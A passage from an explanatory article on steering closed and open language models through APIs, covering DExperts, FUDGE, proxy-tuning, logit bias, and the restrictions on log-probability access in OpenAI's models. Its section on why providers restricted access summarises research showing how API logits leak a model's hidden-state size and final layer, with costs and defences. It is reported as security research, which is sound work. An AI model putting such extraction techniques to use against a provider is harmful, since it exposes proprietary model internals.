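Suppose the base model has separate tokens for "kind" and "kindness", while the expert's tokenizer splits "kindness" into "kind" and "ness". The expert's probability for "kind" then covers both words. Adding the expert's logit for "kind" to the base model's would promote "kind" partly because the expert assigns probability to "kindness". The expert also has no logit to add for the base model's "kindness" token.

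FUDGE has the same requirement. Yang and Klein note that a user can replace the base model with a larger one as long as it divides text into tokens the same way. Self-debiasing avoids the problem because it uses only one model. A reward model can also avoid it if the program converts each candidate continuation to plain text before scoring it, although the text may end in the middle of a word.

Companies often publish the vocabulary of a closed model. Liu, Han and colleagues, who developed proxy-tuning, point out that OpenAI did so for GPT-4, which makes it possible to steer the model with a small open one that shares its vocabulary. Where no such small model exists, they suggest techniques like Twist decoding, a 2022 method for combining different text generators. The 2025 method that converts predictions into bytes also removes the need for a shared vocabulary, but it still requires token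 probabilities from each model, so it doesn't help with an API that withholds them.

### Tests on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on Ada, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The API returned the log probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and DExperts reweighted those tokens and sampled from them.

| Base model | Tokens available | Chance of a toxic continuation, unsteered | Chance of a toxic continuation, steered |
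|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | All | 0.520 | 0.128 |
| GPT-3 Ada | Top 100 | 0.515 | 0.111 |

Ada's average maximum toxicity also fell, from 0.525 to 0.293. The limit of 100 tokens did not visibly harm detoxification, probably because DExperts discards unlikely tokens before steering anyway. Liu and colleagues report only toxicity for this test, so the effect on Ada's fluency is unknown.

The test of proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5 was much more limited. By then, the API for this model returned only the top five log probabilities. It also could not continue a partial reply, so Liu, Han and colleagues could steer only a single token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is A, B, C or D. The helper models came from the Llama-2 family, which has a different vocabulary from GPT-3.5, but only those four letters had to match.

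The aim was to update GPT-3.5's knowledge. Its training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and the 3,531 questions came from news sites between June 2022 and December 2023. For the expert, the researchers searched for ten articles on each question and trained Llama-2-7B on them. The anti-expert was Llama-2-7B without this training.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.4% |
| Llama-2-7B trained on the articles | 37.2% |
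| GPT-3.5 | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with proxy-tuning | 56.5% |

The improvement of 2.3 points is statistically significant, and notable because two weaker models improved a stronger one. But it amounts to only about 80 questions, and the researchers gave the expert an advantage by choosing training articles that matched the test. They also excluded the 1.8% of questions, about 64, for which none of the four answer letters was among the top five tokens. The test shows that five probabilities can be enough to change a choice between known options, but not that they are enough to steer a written answer.

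### When the wanted token is missing from the list

A short list of returned tokens limits steering most when the base model is unlikely to produce the wanted text. In the toy case, the expert contrast at a strength of 1 made C the most likely token, with a probability of 0.48. If the API returns only the top two tokens, A and B, the program can't choose C, even though the expert favours it most, and the probabilities become 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B.

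Steering can fail completely if every token on the list leads to unwanted text. If the opening quotes an argument, the five most likely next words might all be insults, with a combined probability of 0.9. Reweighting would then only change which insult the program chooses. A five-token list would probably also have lacked the four hash signs that proxy-tuning made a large model put before its final answers.

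FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates did little harm in topic control, where many words can lead to the same subject. A short list would do more harm when only a few words can meet the requirement, as with a particular rhyme.

Logit bias can change the probabilities of tokens outside the list. The customer chooses a number for each token they want to adjust, and the provider adds it to that token's logit before sampling. In OpenAI's API, a bias of −100 effectively bans a token.

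A bias that stays the same for a whole response can't depend on context. A penalty on "of" meant for the phrase "full of" would apply in every sentence. But a program that requests one token at a time can send a new bias with each request. DExperts could then run without receiving any probabilities, because the customer would compute the difference between the experts' logits and the provider's server would add it to the base model's logits. The provider may limit how many tokens the customer can adjust. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI allowed at most 300 per request.

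### What OpenAI's API offers in late 2026

According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's main interfaces, customers can still request the log probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position and set a logit bias between −100 and 100. The page warns that support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

The restriction on log probabilities now covers some of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none", a setting that two of the models don't have.

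| Model | Can run without reasoning | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only without reasoning |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | Only without reasoning |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only without reasoning |

A customer who wants to use DExperts or FUDGE therefore has to use one of the last three models without reasoning. The guide does not explain the restriction, and it does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as OpenAI's model for the hardest projects.

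It is less clear whether OpenAI's newer models accept logit bias. *OpenAI Chat Completions*, a reference page that OpenAI did not write, lists it among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. The guide to GPT-6 doesn't list it among the settings to remove, but the newer models may still reject it.

Even full probabilities for the visible answer might not be enough to steer a reasoning model, because its reasoning may already have determined the answer's content. Steering the answer could then change the wording but not the decision. To influence the decision, the program would also have to steer the reasoning. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens separately from visible ones, according to its reference page.

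Other companies set their own limits. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, has a field for top log probabilities in its connectors to IBM's watsonx service and to Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The library can therefore request these probabilities, but some models on either service may not return them.

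### Why providers restricted access

In 2024, two groups of researchers found that token probabilities reveal details that a model's owner wants to keep secret. This is possible for the same reason that a customer could carry out a projection using only logits.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and tokens A, B and C have the vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The logit of C always equals the sum of the logits of A and B. Someone who sees enough outputs will notice this pattern and can conclude that the hidden state has only two numbers, although the vocabulary has three tokens. Real models have tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand numbers in the hidden state, so their logits contain many such patterns.

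Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the size of the hidden state in five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. For under $20, they also recovered the whole final layer of Ada, which Liu and colleagues had steered, and of Babbage, apart from a transformation that the outputs can't determine. They estimated that doing the same for a version of GPT-3.5 would cost up to $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that GPT-3.5's hidden state has about 4,096 numbers.

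One layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering it. But they worried that later attacks might recover more. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

The possible defences differ in how much they interfere with steering:

- Removing logit bias prevents the attack but also stops customers from adjusting tokens outside the list. Carlini and colleagues mention FUDGE and proxy-tuning among the legitimate uses that would suffer.
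- Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens leaves only the crudest form of steering, which did little to detoxify GPT-2.
- Refusing requests that use logit bias and log probabilities together makes the attack about ten times as expensive. DExperts could still work with either setting alone.
- Adding random noise to the logits makes the attack harder but can also make the model less useful.

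Providers limited these settings in 2024 for security reasons, but security didn't require them to remove all access. Security may also not be why OpenAI's reasoning models lack log probabilities, since OpenAI gives no reason in its guide.

Finlayson and colleagues point out that customers can also use the same leak to detect some kinds of change to a model. Liu, Han and colleagues urge companies to share output probabilities so that users can adapt closed models to their own needs.

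### Working with text alone

A customer who receives only text can still generate several responses and keep the best one. This sometimes works better than token-by-token steering, though it is less useful for rare attributes.

OpenAI's API used to make this easier with a setting that returned several responses to one request. According to its reference page, newer models reject that setting, so the program has to send a separate request for each sample.

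*BBox-Adapter* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) selects among candidates after each sentence or reasoning step. The closed model generates several versions of the next step, a small trained model scores them, and the closed model continues from the best ones. This works without token probabilities, but an early choice can rule out a good answer, and the closed model still has to generate good candidates.

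*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to read a question and an answer and write a corrected answer, so the closed model does not have to produce a good version itself. For example, if the original answer insults a customer who has lost a password, the second model can keep the instructions and remove the insult. The second model writes the final text, however, and it may be much weaker than the first, so it may introduce errors in difficult material such as a long proof or a complicated program.

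TIDE, the detoxification method that adds noise to the vectors of the opening, doesn't work through an API that accepts only text. It needs no gradients, but it has to feed the altered vectors into the model.

None of these text-only methods is output rectification as Yi and colleagues define it, although discarding every response without the attribute gives the same distribution that FUDGE is designed to produce. If the definition included any method that changes the distribution of finished responses, output rectification would work on black-box models, but the term would also cover an ordinary filter and would no longer be specific to editing vectors or probabilities.

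Yi and colleagues also recommend in-context learning for black-box models. It needs only text and is now the more realistic choice for many customers of closed models.

### Who can use the methods

A company that owns a model can use every method in the table, because it can read and edit hidden states and reweight all the tokens without sending a request for each one. It could also offer steering as a service. A customer might choose an attribute and a strength, and the company would apply the edit on its own servers without returning any probabilities.

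Anyone with enough computing power to run an open-weight model has the same technical access. Customers of a hosting service have less, but they may be able to use FUDGE, DExperts or self-debiasing if the service returns token probabilities and can continue a partial answer.

Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, so an operator may have to accept a less capable model to get this control. A moderately capable model may be good enough for a chatbot that answers questions about train times, and steering could make it less likely to insult passengers. But an operator who needs the strongest available model for legal or scientific work will usually have to rely on instructions, selection and correction.
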